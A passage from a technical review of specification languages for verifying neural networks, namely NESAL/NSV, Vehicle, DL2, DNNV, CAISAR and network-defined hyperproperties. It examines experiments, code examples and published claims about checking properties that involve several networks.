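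To keep the tasks tractable, the experiments use digits shrunk to 14×14 pixels for P2 and traffic signs shrunk to 16×16 pixels throughout. The traffic-sign networks have 256 inputs, one per pixel, so the signs must also have been converted to greyscale. The English wording of P3 mentions two networks with different architectures, but the layer sizes listed for them are identical.

P1 gave ten tasks, one for each class. P2 gave 200, one for each combination of ten values of ε between 0.05 and 0.14 and twenty values of δ between 1 and 20. P3 gave ten, one for each ε. Xie and colleagues ran the full set five times on each of the two datasets, with newly trained networks each time, for a total of 5·2·(10 + 200 + 10) = 2,200 tasks. Each task had a time limit of 1,800 seconds on a laptop processor.

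On MNIST, NSV ran out of time on one P1 task and found a counterexample in every other task. On GTSRB, it finished every task, proving P1 for all the networks and finding counterexamples to P2 and P3 every time.

### Were the proofs vacuous?

The GTSRB proofs of P1 are the only proofs in the experiment, and they are probably vacuous. In the extended version, Xie and colleagues attribute them to the low resolution of the images. In the conference version, they also suspect that the detectors did not detect their class.

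The MNIST results make this explanation more likely. P1 covers every possible input, so if a detector fires on a patch of noise, the classifier must output c on that noise too. In every MNIST task that finished, the classifier failed to do this on at least one input. It would be strange for every traffic-sign classifier to satisfy P1 unless the detectors never fired.

Training may explain better than low resolution why a detector would never fire on any input. Low resolution can make a detector inaccurate, but it doesn't obviously stop it from ever firing. If the training images were spread evenly over the 43 classes, a detector that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time, and training a network with three hidden layers of five neurons could easily produce such a detector.

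The solver could settle the matter by checking whether any input makes g fire. This query omits f and, for the GTSRB detectors, involves only 15 hidden neurons. A solution would show that the detector fires on some input, though possibly only on noise. Running the detector on labelled photographs of class c would show whether it also fires on real signs. Neither version of the paper reports either check.

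Such checks are routine in other kinds of verification. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues published in 2001 an efficient procedure for detecting vacuity, and commercial model checkers (programs that test a system's behaviour against a logical formula) now include vacuity checks as standard.

If the detectors never fired, the solver could complete each proof by finding a contradiction within the detector's 15 neurons, without analyzing f. In that case, the experiment shows that NSV can find counterexamples, but it has no example of NSV proving a property that depends on both networks.

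### What the counterexamples are worth

Xie and colleagues attribute the large number of counterexamples to not having trained their networks to satisfy any of the properties. The number is also less impressive than it looks, because the tasks overlap. If an image refutes P2 at ε = 0.05 and δ = 1, the autoencoder's error on it is at most 0.05 and the confidence of f is at most 1, so the same image refutes P2 at every larger ε and δ. One image can thus be a counterexample for all 200 settings for a given pair of networks. Similarly, one image on which two networks differ by more than 0.14 is a counterexample for all ten settings of P3. If each repetition used one pair of networks for all the settings, which the task count suggests, the 2,200 tasks contain about 5·2·(10 + 1 + 1) = 120 separate results.

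P3 was likely to fail because it compares raw scores, and ordinary training does not make separately trained networks agree on those. If every score of g is exactly 1 higher than the corresponding score of f, the two networks classify every image identically but still violate P3. The pre-condition "true" also extends the comparison to noise and to pixel values outside the range that images use.

P2 tests only the confidence of f, not whether c is correct, and even the confidence is an odd quantity. With ten classes, it is

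conf = y_c − (sum of the other nine scores)/10

if |y₁| in the printed formula means the number of classes. (If it meant the length of the score vector, the formula would no longer be linear.) Suppose class c and one other class both score 10, and the remaining eight score −10. The network is undecided between two classes, yet its confidence is 17, enough to pass for any δ up to 16. Adding 200 to all ten scores would change no classification but would raise the confidence by 20 on every image. A counterexample to P2 is thus an image with a low value of this particular formula, and the network may well have classified it correctly.

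Xie and colleagues also claim that specification networks lead to more informative counterexamples. To test this, they removed the autoencoder from P2 and used the original Marabou to check the remaining one-network property on the MNIST networks. They report that the counterexamples were often random noise and that they could find none that looked close to the dataset. They print two counterexamples to the full P2 next to some of these, and describe the two as much more meaningful. They don't explain how they picked these two from the 1,000 P2 tasks on MNIST, how many of the others resembled digits, or how to measure the resemblance.

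The formula itself provides a better argument for their claim. Every counterexample to P2 differs from its reconstruction by at most 0.14 in each pixel. The autoencoder has a single hidden layer of ten neurons, so ten numbers determine the whole reconstruction, and hardly any random pattern of 196 pixels is that close to its reconstruction. The autoencoder therefore excludes most noise, although, as with the averaging autoencoder, a small error doesn't guarantee a realistic image.

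### The question of size

Xie and colleagues stress that they were not interested in NSV's speed or its ability to scale to huge networks. Their largest pair of networks has 210 hidden neurons. They hope for new algorithms, based for example on abstract interpretation, that can reason about several interdependent networks.

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, include NESAL among the solver-based methods that often scale too poorly to be practical. They check a driving rule, "brake if there is a red light or a car in front", on an object detector and an action selector with six layers each. Their method avoids the case-by-case search by computing bounds on the probability that the rule is satisfied. But it covers only small changes to a given image, whereas P1 covers every image, and if the bounds are too loose, it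 can neither prove the rule nor produce a counterexample.

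## The Vehicle specification language: networks as typed functions

A NESAL triple gives every network application its own input and output variables and connects them with equations. Vehicle instead treats a network as a function, so a formula can call it anywhere a function call is allowed. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes the language and its compiler, which turns one specification into verifier queries, a loss function for training, and code for a theorem prover.

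### What a file contains

In the syntax of the current manual, the running example reads:

```
type Image = Tensor Real [2]

@network
f : Image -> Tensor Real [1]

@network
g : Image -> Tensor Real [1]

validImage : Image -> Bool
validImage x = forall i . 0 <= x ! i <= 1

@property
brakes : Bool
brakes = forall x . validImage x and g x ! 0 > 0 => f x ! 0 > 0
```

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. `Tensor Real [2]` is the type of vectors of two real numbers, and `Tensor Real [28, 28]` is the type of 28-by-28 images. Older Vehicle files use `Rat` instead of `Real`. The expression `x ! i` picks out element i of `x`, counting from 0. Both networks return a vector containing one number, so the `! 0` after each call extracts that number.

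The two `@network` declarations give a name and a type and nothing else. The user supplies the trained networks on the command line:

```
vehicle verify \
  --specification brake.vcl \
  --network f:controller.onnx \
  --network g:detector.onnx \
  --verifier Marabou
```

Users can repeat the `--network` option for this purpose, according to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* page. Vehicle deliberately keeps the network files out of the specification so that users can train, test or verify a range of candidate networks with the same specification, as its *Networks* page explains. To check the second controller of the running example after the first, the user changes one file name.

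`@property` marks a statement that must hold. A file may contain several, and the `--property` option selects among them. `@parameter` declares a value that the user supplies later. For example, `--parameter epsilon:0.1` sets a tolerance named `epsilon`. `@dataset` does the same for data too large to write into the file. A quantifier can range over all possible inputs or over a finite collection, which the compiler expands into a conjunction. Robustness around 10,000 test images can therefore be written as one property in Vehicle instead of 10,000 NESAL triples.

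Explicit quantifiers also make it easy to ask whether a detector ever fires, the check missing from the traffic-sign experiment with NSV:

```
@property
detectorFires : Bool
detectorFires = exists x . validImage x and g x ! 0 > 0
```

If the verifier finds such an image, Vehicle reports it as a witness, so the user doesn't need NESAL's detour through a negated claim.

In both languages, a quantified variable ranges over all real vectors unless the formula restricts it with a condition such as `validImage x`. Vehicle's *Quantifiers* page warns that omitting the restriction can produce spurious counterexamples, such as the point outside the square where the safe second controller fails.

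### Calling a network is applying a function

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, print a grammar for a fragment of the language. Leaving out arithmetic and a few other forms, it comes to this, with v for a name, t for a type, e for an expression and n for a size:

```
declaration:  v : t ; v = e  |  @network v : t
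              |  @property v = e  |  @parameter v : t
type:         t -> t  |  Bool  |  Real  |  Tensor t [n]  |  Index n
expression:   v  |  e e  |  not e  |  e and e  |  e => e
              |  forall v . e  |  if e then e else e
              |  e <= e  |  [e, ..., e]  |  e ! e
```

The grammar has no special form for calling a network. A network's name is an ordinary name v, and a call is the form `e e`, one expression applied to another. Two typing rules do the rest. The first restricts what a user may declare: a network's type must be Tensor Real ds₁ → Tensor Real ds₂, where ds₁ and ds₂ are lists of dimensions. The second covers the application of any function, networks included:

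if Γ ⊢ e₁ : A → B and Γ ⊢ e₂ : A, then Γ ⊢ e₁ e₂ : B

Here Γ lists the names declared so far with their types, and "Γ ⊢ e : A" means that, given those names, e has type A. The printed rule is more general, because in Vehicle the type of a result may depend on the argument. It also seems to contain a misprint, since it substitutes the argument's type into the result type, where the standard rule substitutes the argument itself. This makes no difference for networks, because their dimensions are fixed.

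Suppose `encode` has type Tensor Real [784] → Tensor Real [16], `decode` has type Tensor Real [16] → Tensor Real [784], and x is an image of 784 pixels. By the rule for function application, `encode x` has type Tensor Real [16]. `decode` takes an input of that type, so `decode (encode x)` has type Tensor Real [784]. The rule requires only that the argument have the right type, whether it is a variable, a sum, a rescaled image or another network's output. A formula can therefore call any number of networks, nested to any depth. According to Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, the compiler that translates specifications into verifier queries supports such nested calls of several networks.

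The types let the compiler catch shape errors. If a user writes `decode x`, the compiler reports an error before any verifier starts. The car-controller listing that Daggitt and colleagues published in 2025 contains an error of this kind, because it declares the function `safeOutput` for vectors of length 1 but applies it to vectors of length 2.

The types don't catch unit errors. In the Vehicle tutorial on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, `UnnormalisedInput`, the type of unscaled inputs, is only another name for the type of scaled inputs, so a user who forgets to scale gets no error. The tutorial's comments also give speeds in metres per second, although the property requires a speed of at least 980, which would be nearly three times the speed of sound. Feet per second would be plausible. Vehicle ignores comments, so the proof is unaffected, but the comments would mislead an aviation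 expert reading the specification.

### Monotonicity and reconstruction

Monotonicity calls one network twice:

```
@network
h : Tensor Real [3] -> Tensor Real [1]

below : Tensor Real [3] -> Tensor Real [3] -> Bool
below x y = forall i . x ! i <= y ! i

@property
monotone : Bool
monotone = forall x y . below x y => h x ! 0 <= h y ! 0
```

Unlike the NESAL triple, this version doesn't need names for the two outputs, because the comparison can use `h x` and `h y` directly. The user declares `h` once and supplies one ONNX file. This version also defines the ordering of vectors explicitly, where NESAL relies on the reader to understand "≤", and other properties in the file can reuse the definition. The README of the Vehicle package opens with a related property, monotonicity in the third input alone. To express that property, the user would replace `below` with a function that requires the first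 two inputs to be equal in `x` and `y`.

The contrast is sharper when one network feeds another. To say that an encoder and a decoder together reproduce every image to within ε, a user writes:

```
type Image = Tensor Real [784]
type Code  = Tensor Real [16]

@network
encode : Image -> Code

@network
decode : Code -> Image

@parameter
epsilon : Real

validImage : Image -> Bool
validImage x = forall i . 0 <= x ! i <= 1

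close : Image -> Image -> Bool
close x y = forall i . -epsilon <= x ! i - y ! i <= epsilon

@property
reconstructs : Bool
reconstructs = forall x . validImage x => close x (decode (encode x))
```

In NESAL the user had to give the decoder its own input variable and tie it to the encoder's output in the post-condition. Vehicle has no such variable, so the user can't get the link wrong. The compiler writes the link between the two networks, and the verifier still has to handle it.

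This property would almost certainly fail as written, because `validImage` accepts random noise as well as pictures. It may also be slow to check. The *Verifying a specification* page warns that an "and" underneath a `forall` tends to increase the number of queries. The conclusion here has 1,568 inequalities, two for each pixel, and a counterexample has to break only one of them, so the compiler may have to produce 1,568 queries. If `close` is on the left of the arrow, as in the autoencoder property that limits a requirement to realistic inputs, a counterexample must satisfy all 1,568 inequalities, so they can share a query.

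Vehicle could thus express everything in Xie and colleagues' experiments, but its designers have not promoted it for that purpose. In 2025 Daggitt and colleagues wrote that their method does not easily apply to computer vision, which lacks clear criteria of correctness. Xie and colleagues introduced specification networks to address that problem. Vehicle still lacks worked examples with several networks, as the manual's pages on networks, quantifiers, verification and training use only one at a time.

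### The embedding gap

Vehicle's designers were concerned with a different problem, which arises even with a single network. People state requirements in metres or radians, but a network usually receives inputs that have been shifted and scaled to a convenient range.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues break the problem down as follows. A program s contains a network f. Before calling it, the program converts a quantity from the problem into a vector, a step they call embedding, and afterwards it converts the result back. To prove that the program has a property Ψ, one needs a requirement Φ in problem quantities, a requirement Ξ on vectors, and three proofs:

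- ∀h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)), so that anything meeting Φ makes the program safe;
- ∀h: Ξ(h) ⇒ Φ(unembed ∘ h ∘ embed), so that any network meeting Ξ also meets Φ once the conversions surround it;
- Ξ(f), so that the trained network meets Ξ.

People can do the first in an interactive theorem prover, a program in which a person builds a proof and the computer checks each step. Neural network verifiers do the third. Neither tool suits the second. Verifiers can't reason about arbitrary conversion code, and writing out Ξ by hand in a theorem prover is impractical when it may involve tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method the embedding gap. The tutorial instead uses the term for the mismatch between problem quantities and the network's inputs.

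Their example is a car on a road 6 metres wide with a cross-wind. The controller receives the current and the previous sensor reading of the car's distance from the centre line, x₀ and x₁, and returns a change of velocity y. The proof that the car stays on the road requires

−1.25 < y + 2x₀ − x₁ < 1.25

whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. An engineer can recognise 3.25 as half the road's width plus the largest sensor error, 0.25. But the network takes readings scaled from the range −4 to 4 into the range 0 to 1, so it receives u = (x + 4)/8. For the verifier, the limits on each reading become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the requirement becomes

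2.75 < y + 16u₀ − 8u₁ < 5.25

The second version is hard to recognise as a statement about the road. In Vehicle, the user writes the first version, defines a function `normalise`, and calls `controller (normalise x)`, which is allowed because a network's input may be any expression. The compiler derives the second version and splits its negation into two queries, one for each way the double inequality can fail.

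Vehicle also converts results back into problem units. In the tutorial, its counterexample to an ACAS Xu property has a distance of about 1,799.99, an angle of 0.057, an intruder heading of 3.09999732, and speeds of 980 and 960. The property applies only to headings of at least 3.10, so this point lies outside the region by about 0.000003, probably because of rounding in the conversion. To check for a genuine counterexample, a user can set the heading to 3.10 and run the network again.

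A specification for one network can avoid conversions by using that network's own units throughout. This doesn't work for two networks that scale the same scene differently. Suppose a second team retrains the running example's detector on pixels from −1 to 1. The detector now receives w = 2x − 1 and computes max(0, (w₁ + w₂)/2), which equals the old output max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) on every image. The controller still takes pixels from 0 to 1.

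If the property still contains `g x`, it type-checks, since both networks take two real numbers. But on the nearly black image (0.1, 0.1) the detector then receives 0.1 and 0.1 when it should receive −0.8 and −0.8. It returns 0.1 and fires. The second controller returns −0.7 and does not brake, so a safe controller fails. The correct version converts the image for the detector:

```
forDetector : Image -> Image
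forDetector x = foreach i . 2 * x ! i - 1

@property
brakes : Bool
brakes = forall x . validImage x and g (forDetector x) ! 0 > 0
                    => f x ! 0 > 0
```

`foreach` builds a vector from a formula for its elements. NESAL can express the same link with the equation v = 2u − 1 in the pre-condition, but every triple that involves both networks has to repeat it. In Vehicle, the function is defined once and can be used throughout the file. Outputs also need converting when, for example, one network estimates a distance in metres and another on a scale from 0 to 1.

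The method covers only conversions that are linear, apart from added constants. It can handle subtracting an average and dividing by a fixed number, but Vehicle will not generate queries for a conversion that divides each image by its own average brightness.

### Training against two networks

Ordinary training rarely produces a network that satisfies a logical property, as NSV's long list of counterexamples illustrates. Vehicle can therefore also compile a property into a loss function, a function whose value training reduces. The translation uses a differentiable logic, which replaces true and false with a measure of how badly a formula fails. Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training* chapter traces the idea to 2018 work on propositional logic, which the DL2 system extended to part of first-order logic in 2019.

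In DL2, the inequality a ≤ b costs max(0, a − b), and "or" multiplies the costs of its two sides. "If g fires, f brakes" is the same as "g(x) ≤ 0 or f(x) > 0", so apart from the borderline case f(x) = 0 it costs

max(0, g(x)) · max(0, −f(x))

For the first controller, the loss at the counterexample (0.1, 1) is 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01. Raising f(x) or lowering g(x) reduces this loss. Training could therefore repair the controller or suppress the detector, and the loss function does not favour either.

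According to Vehicle's *Training with a specification* page, the compiled loss function takes one Python function for each network that the property names. All the page's examples have one network, and it gives no rule for choosing which of two to train. In those examples, the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the weights, changes only the weights it is given, so a user can train a controller against a fixed detector by passing both networks to the loss function but only the controller's weights to the optimiser. If the optimiser gets the detector's weights too, training can satisfy the property by producing a detector that never fires.

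A detector in the antecedent also leaves a gradient search with no direction to follow wherever the detector does not fire, because the loss and its gradient are both zero there. The Vehicle reference for the training functions describes a default sampler that takes ten points and moves each five steps along the gradient to look for violations. If it draws the points at random from the square, all ten miss the running example's triangle of counterexamples about 82% of the time. When they do, the property contributes nothing to that training step. Users can replace the sampler, for example with one that starts from images on which the detector is known to fire.

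The same documentation gives Vehicle's own logic as the default in one place and DL2 in another, so it is safer to choose one explicitly. With either logic, a trained network may still violate the property, as Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge, so it has to be verified after training.

### Export to theorem provers

A proof about a controller is usually one step in a larger argument. In the car example, the goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road, which depends on the wind, the sensor and the car's motion as well as the network. Vehicle therefore exports verified properties to theorem provers, where a user can reason about the rest of the system.

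In 2025 the only finished export was to the prover Agda. In 2026 Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues added exports to Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the car's safety in all four provers. These proofs cover any number of time steps, which automatic tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings usually can't do. In Rocq they also verified a medical device whose state changes continuously, which to their knowledge was the first result of its kind in a general-purpose prover. The car and the medical device each contain only one network.

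Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* page explains that the exported code declares the network as an unknown function of the right type, so the prover never runs it. In Agda, a command proves the exported property by calling Vehicle and checking a stored verification result. Vehicle keeps a hash, a short fingerprint, of every network file used in the verification, and the check fails if a file has changed. For a two-network property, retraining either the detector or the controller therefore invalidates the proof. Rocq can use the stored result in the same way. The Isabelle export has no such link, so users must make sure themselves that the exported property is up to date.

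The documentation has no example with two networks, but by the same scheme each would become a separate unknown function. To prove from the exported stop-sign rule that the car stops at stop signs, the user would still have to assume, as in NESAL, that the detector misses no sign. The theorem prover can't run g to test this, so the user has to add it as a named axiom, which a reviewer can at least find and question.

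The result also depends on the compiler. In 2025 Daggitt and colleagues reported machine-checked proofs that the translations to queries and to loss functions are correct, but they had not formalised the translation to theorem provers. In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues concede that a specification's meaning could change when it is exported, but argue that the risk is low because the language is small.

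### Documented limits

Each network in Vehicle has exactly one input tensor and one output tensor, although ONNX allows several. The *Networks* page describes this as a matter of implementation rather than a fundamental restriction. It affects specification networks that compare things, such as one that scores the similarity of two images. The user can stack two images of the same shape, as in `similar [x, y]`, if the ONNX file expects a single tensor of that form. A network that takes an image and a speed as separate inputs needs a new ONNX file that takes both in a single vector. Vehicle does not allow Boolean inputs, and all dimensions must be constants.

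Further limits apply only to verification. Quantified variables must appear linearly, so a formula may contain 2x but not x · x, or x · y if both are variables. When a user breaks this rule, the compiler reports the source of the non-linear term, which helps in specifications that can exceed 300 lines. Daggitt and colleagues stress that Vehicle makes specifications easier to read and write, but it does not let users check any property that Marabou, the only verifier the manual lists, could not already check.

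The last restriction concerns "for all" and "there exists". Either may appear in a property, and "and" may join a statement of each kind, so a user can combine `brakes` and `detectorFires` into one. But neither may stand inside the scope of the other, since a query can only ask whether some values exist. The manual's example of a forbidden property is

```
forall y . exists x . f x == y
```

which claims that f can produce every output. Rewriting it as `forall y . not (forall x . f x != y)` does not help, because the two are logically equivalent and the compiler goes by meaning rather than spelling.

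The claim that a generator can come close to every realistic image has this form. Vehicle has notation for it, which NESAL lacks. Vehicle's *Quantifiers* page lists full support for infinite quantifiers in training and in all four theorem provers, but only partial support in verification. A user can therefore write the claim, train the generator towards it, and export it to Agda or Rocq as an unproved assumption, but can't have a verifier check it.

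## Other languages that let formulas call networks

DL2, whose differentiable logic Vehicle offers for training, also has a query language that let formulas call several networks before NESAL or Vehicle existed. In *DL2*, Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) used this language to search for images on which two classifiers disagree and for generated images that fool a classifier.

### DL2: searching for an example

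A DL2 query looks like a database query. The user loads the networks outside the query and then calls them by name inside it. For the running example, the search for a counterexample would read:

```
find x[2]
where x in [0, 1],
      G(x) > 0,
      F(x) <= 0
return x
```

`find` can declare several unknowns, each with its size, so monotonicity is no harder to write than the stop-sign rule. Network calls can also be nested. One of the published queries contains the condition `class(M_NN1(M_ACGAN_G(n, 1))) = 7`, where the generator `M_ACGAN_G` turns 100 numbers into a picture of a 1 and the classifier `M_NN1` must misclassify it as a 7. A formula can also refer to a single hidden neuron, which NESAL has no notation for.

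DL2 answers a query by minimising a loss that is zero exactly when all the conditions hold. The losses of conditions joined by "and" are added together. Simple ranges such as `x in [0, 1]` stay out of the loss and go straight to the optimiser as bounds. A strict inequality gets a fixed penalty, 1 in the experiments, when its two sides are equal. Since the detector's output is never negative, the loss for the query above, with the first controller, comes to

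[g(x) = 0] + max(0, x₁ − 0.2)

where the bracket is 1 if the detector does not fire and 0 if it does.

Suppose plain gradient descent starts at (0.5, 0.9). The detector fires there, so the loss is 0.3, and lowering x₁ to 0.2 brings it to zero at (0.2, 0.9), which is a counterexample. From (0.5, 0.2), the same descent ends at (0.2, 0.2), where the detector does not fire. The loss there is 1 and flat in every direction, so the search gets stuck. About 18% of random starting points lead to a counterexample, compared with the 2% that random testing would hit. Because most starting points still fail, DL2 restarts from newly sampled values when it makes no progress.

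Fischer and colleagues criticise an older system, Probabilistic Soft Logic, because it too can have zero gradients at points that are not solutions. Their translation of the logic avoids this problem in the example they give, but a ReLU inside a network can reintroduce it. Here the user can avoid it by stating the condition on the detector's score before the ReLU, x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0, because the loss then decreases towards the region where the detector fires.

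No counterexample exists for the second controller, so DL2 would search until it ran out of time. It would do the same if a counterexample existed but the optimiser kept missing it. An image that DL2 finds is conclusive, because anyone can run the networks on it, but a failed search does not prove that no counterexample exists. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether their unsolved queries have solutions.

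Searching without proof takes much less computation. The DL2 experiments used 18 query templates on five image datasets, with ten queries per template and dataset and a limit of two minutes each. Seven of the templates are queries for an input that two classifiers label differently. By the published counts, DL2 solved 308 of the 330 queries from these seven. The networks included VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which take 224-by-224-pixel colour images, whereas the largest pair in the NSV experiments had 210 hidden neurons. Of the 22 failures, ten came from a single template on ImageNet, which required the image to stay close to a given photograph. Another eight came from the template in which a generator feeds both classifiers.

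One template adds a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, and requires `D(i) < 0.1`. The discriminator acts as a specification network for the concept "realistic". Discriminators usually give real images high scores, so the condition as printed would select images that look fake. The paper's supplement does not state which convention these discriminators follow.

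DL2 can also train networks towards a property, and some of its training constraints call the same network on two unknown inputs, such as a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change between two points. On the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, training raised the measured rate at which this condition held from 0% to 98.64%, while classification accuracy fell from 92.79% to 81.10%. The rate at which the condition holds is estimated from samples, so a network with a rate of 100% could still violate it somewhere.

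### DNNV: formulas in Python

Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, wanted proofs, and their difficulty was that every verifier had its own input format. Some had their properties written into the program code, so that a new property meant recompiling the verifier. DNNV takes one network and one property and translates them for any of 13 verifiers. Users write the property in DNNP, a language embedded in Python. Shortened, the paper's example of local robustness is

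```
N = Network("N")
Forall(x_, Implies((x - e) < x_ < (x + e),
                   argmax(N(x_)) == argmax(N(x))))
```

`Network("N")` declares a network whose file the user supplies at run time, and formulas call it like any Python function. The formula calls `N` twice, but only the call on `x_` counts as a network application because `x` is a known image.

According to DNNV's *Introduction to DNNP*, the tool supports only universal properties over a single network input variable. This rules out monotonicity, fairness and global robustness, which each need network calls on two unknown inputs. According to DNNV's *Networks* page, an unknown input must also be a bare variable, which excludes both `N((x - mean) / std)` and `F(G(x))`. The collision-avoidance property in DNNV's *Examples* therefore rescales the bounds on the input, whereas a Vehicle user would rescale the input itself.

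For chains of networks the language has a separate operation:

```
Ni = Network("Ni")
No = Network("No")
N = No.compose(Ni)
Forall(x, N(x) > 0)
```

Here `N` feeds the output of `Ni` to `No`. The manual declares both networks as `Network("Ni")`, apparently by mistake. Networks with the same name refer to the same model, so the manual's code would feed a network its own output. Version 0.6.0, the newest in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dnnv*, fixed the use of composition in properties, so the feature is implemented and not only described in the manual.

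It is less clear whether DNNV accepts the stop-sign rule. The formula `Forall(x, Implies(G(x) > 0, F(x) > 0))` has one input variable and applies both networks to it directly, so it stays within the documented limits. But neither the paper nor the manual gives an example with two networks side by side, and both define a verification problem as one network paired with one property. A user would need to test this before relying on it.

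The translation itself uses an idea that returns below in the work of Boetius and Leue: it turns part of the property into a piece of network. DNNV's *Property Reduction* explains it for DroNet, a network that steers a small drone. For each camera image DroNet returns a collision probability P and a steering angle S, and the property is that if P is at most 0.1, then S lies within 5 degrees of straight ahead. DNNV negates this and splits the result into two problems, one for each direction in which the drone might turn too far. For angles below −5 it attaches two ReLU neurons to the end of DroNet and adds up their outputs:

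max(0, P − 0.1) + max(0, S + 5)

Each neuron is zero if its condition for a violation holds. An image with P = 0.05 and S = −8 gives 0 + 0, which is a violation, while P = 0.05 and S = 2 gives 0 + 7. The verifier only has to show that the sum is never zero. Even a verifier built for robustness can do this once DNNV adds a second output, fixed at zero, for comparison.

DNNV returns "unsat" for a proof, "sat" for a counterexample and "unknown" otherwise. It confirms each counterexample by running the network on it. Shriver and colleagues report that DNNV's translation raised verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%.

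### Was the assertion language the first?

When Xie and colleagues published NESAL in 2022, they wrote that they knew of no earlier proposal for neuro-symbolic verification of neural networks, hardware or software. Their related work section does not discuss DL2.

DL2 formulas combine logic with any number of trained networks, including generators and discriminators that describe the inputs rather than being tested themselves. However, DL2 cannot prove that no counterexample exists. If verification means proof, as it does for Xie and colleagues, DL2 does not contradict their claim.

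DNNV's composition feature is a more serious challenge. The manual suggests using it to put a generative model in front of a network, which restricts a property to inputs that the model can produce, and credits the idea to Toledo and colleagues. Their 2021 paper used learned models of the data with verifiers that can return proofs. A generator in that position can't serve as a condition elsewhere in the formula, such as "if this image contains a stop sign".

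The claim is too broad as worded, because earlier work had used trained networks in both logical queries and verification problems. NESAL's new step was to let a trained network stand for any concept, anywhere in a formula that a verifier then tries to prove. The experiments demonstrated this only weakly, because the only proofs they produced were probably vacuous.

### CAISAR and the single-application claim

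CAISAR comes from the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission. Its language extends WhyML, which programmers use to specify and verify ordinary software. A network is a value that the specification loads from a file, and the operator `@@` applies it to a vector. With a predicate `in_square` defined elsewhere, the running example looks roughly like this:

```
goal brakes:
  let f = read_model "controller.onnx" in
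  let g = read_model "detector.onnx" in
  forall x: vector t.
    has_length x 2 -> in_square x ->
    (0.0:t) .< (g @@ x)[0] -> (0.0:t) .< (f @@ x)[0]
```

The type `t` stands for 64-bit floating-point numbers, whereas NESAL and Vehicle use real numbers. The condition `has_length x 2` is necessary because CAISAR, unlike Vehicle, does not record a vector's size in its type. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that recording the size this way could prevent common errors.

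According to its release notes (CAISAR, 2024), CAISAR has supported such goals since version 2.0, released in June 2024. That version can verify several networks at once, including compositions in which one network feeds another, by generating a new ONNX file that contains the networks and parts of the specification. DNNV similarly attaches its two neurons to DroNet. CAISAR's support is limited to "particular patterns", which the notes don't list, so it is unclear whether monotonicity, which has two unknown inputs, is among them.

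CAISAR passes goals to verifiers such as Marabou, nnenum and α,β-CROWN, which can prove them, and to AIMOS, which only tests a network on altered inputs. The meaning of CAISAR's answer therefore depends on which program produced it.

In their paper on compiling specifications, Daggitt and colleagues claim that specifications in existing languages, such as those of DNNV and CAISAR, can contain only one application of one network, and so cannot express monotonicity or relationships between networks.

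The claim is wrong for CAISAR. The compilation paper targets VNN-LIB 2.0, which dates from December 2025, well after the CAISAR release that added support for several networks. Cordeiro and colleagues, including Daggitt, also stated in 2025 that CAISAR can handle specifications involving multiple networks. The verifier still receives a single merged network, and a footnote in the compilation paper describes merging as the community's workaround. However, the claim concerns what a specification may contain, and a CAISAR user can refer to two networks in one specification and leave the merging to the tool.

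The claim is about half right for DNNV. DNNV allows only one input variable, so it can't express monotonicity, as Daggitt and colleagues say. But a property can involve two networks by composing them, although it then refers to the pair by a single name.

The same passage also describes the compilation algorithms of both tools as unpublished, but the DNNV manual sets out the reduction step by step. The passage says that existing languages allow at most a restricted class of input transformations. This fits DNNV, which allows none. CAISAR is less restrictive, since version 2.0 came with a collision-avoidance example that defines its own functions for scaling inputs and unscaling outputs.

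DL2 has allowed nested network calls since 2019, although Daggitt and colleagues say that no other neural network specification language allows arbitrarily nested calls of any number of networks. Their claim is safer if it covers only languages that compile to verifier queries. Among those, neither CAISAR's patterns nor DNNV's composition allows arbitrary nesting.

Papers in this field often describe rival languages incorrectly, so the manuals are a safer source. Cordeiro and colleagues write that NESAL has no implementation, although Xie and colleagues built NSV for it. They also write that DNNP lacks quantifiers, although every DNNP property in the manual begins with `Forall`. Daggitt and colleagues made a fairer criticism in 2022, which is that DNNP is hard to connect to a theorem prover because it has no types and takes its meaning from Python.

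### Writing the requirement as a network

DNNV hides its extra neurons from the user. In Boetius and Leue's network-defined hyperproperties, the specification consists of such additions. An input network supplies the points to compare, and a satisfaction network returns a negative number if the outputs violate the requirement.

To see how this works for monotonicity, take a network f with inputs between 0 and 1. The search runs over a point x and a vector d of increases, both with coordinates between 0 and 1. The input network returns x and

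x′ = min(x + d, 1)

with the minimum taken in each coordinate. A ReLU can compute it, because min(a, 1) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a). The satisfaction network returns f(x′) − f(x). No increase is negative, so x ≤ x′ always holds, and any pair with x ≤ x′ arises from the choice d = x′ − x. The property therefore holds if and only if the whole chain never returns a negative number.

For a network that computes x₁ − x₂, setting x = (0, 0) and d = (0, 1) gives x′ = (0, 1) and a result of −1, which is a counterexample. The input network translates this counterexample back into the two points a person would want to see.

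The chain takes one vector and returns one number, so a verifier for single networks can check it, provided the verifier accepts networks that branch and rejoin. The verifier then returns a proof or a counterexample, as with NESAL. The query only has to give the ranges of x and d, because the input network enforces the relation between x and x′.

This encoding is harder to read than NESAL's, which expresses the same property in one line, `x ≤ x′` before and `y ≤ y′` after. Here a reader has to work out which pairs the input network can produce. If someone wrote x′ = x + d/2 by mistake, the chain would skip every pair with an increase above one half, and the result would not reveal the error. This error is harmless for monotonicity, because a larger increase can be split into two smaller ones, but it would not be harmless for other relations.

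Of the two auxiliary networks, the input network could be a trained generator instead of one built by hand. The property would then cover the generator's images, with the same limitation as in the cGAN benchmark.

### Naming a concept in words

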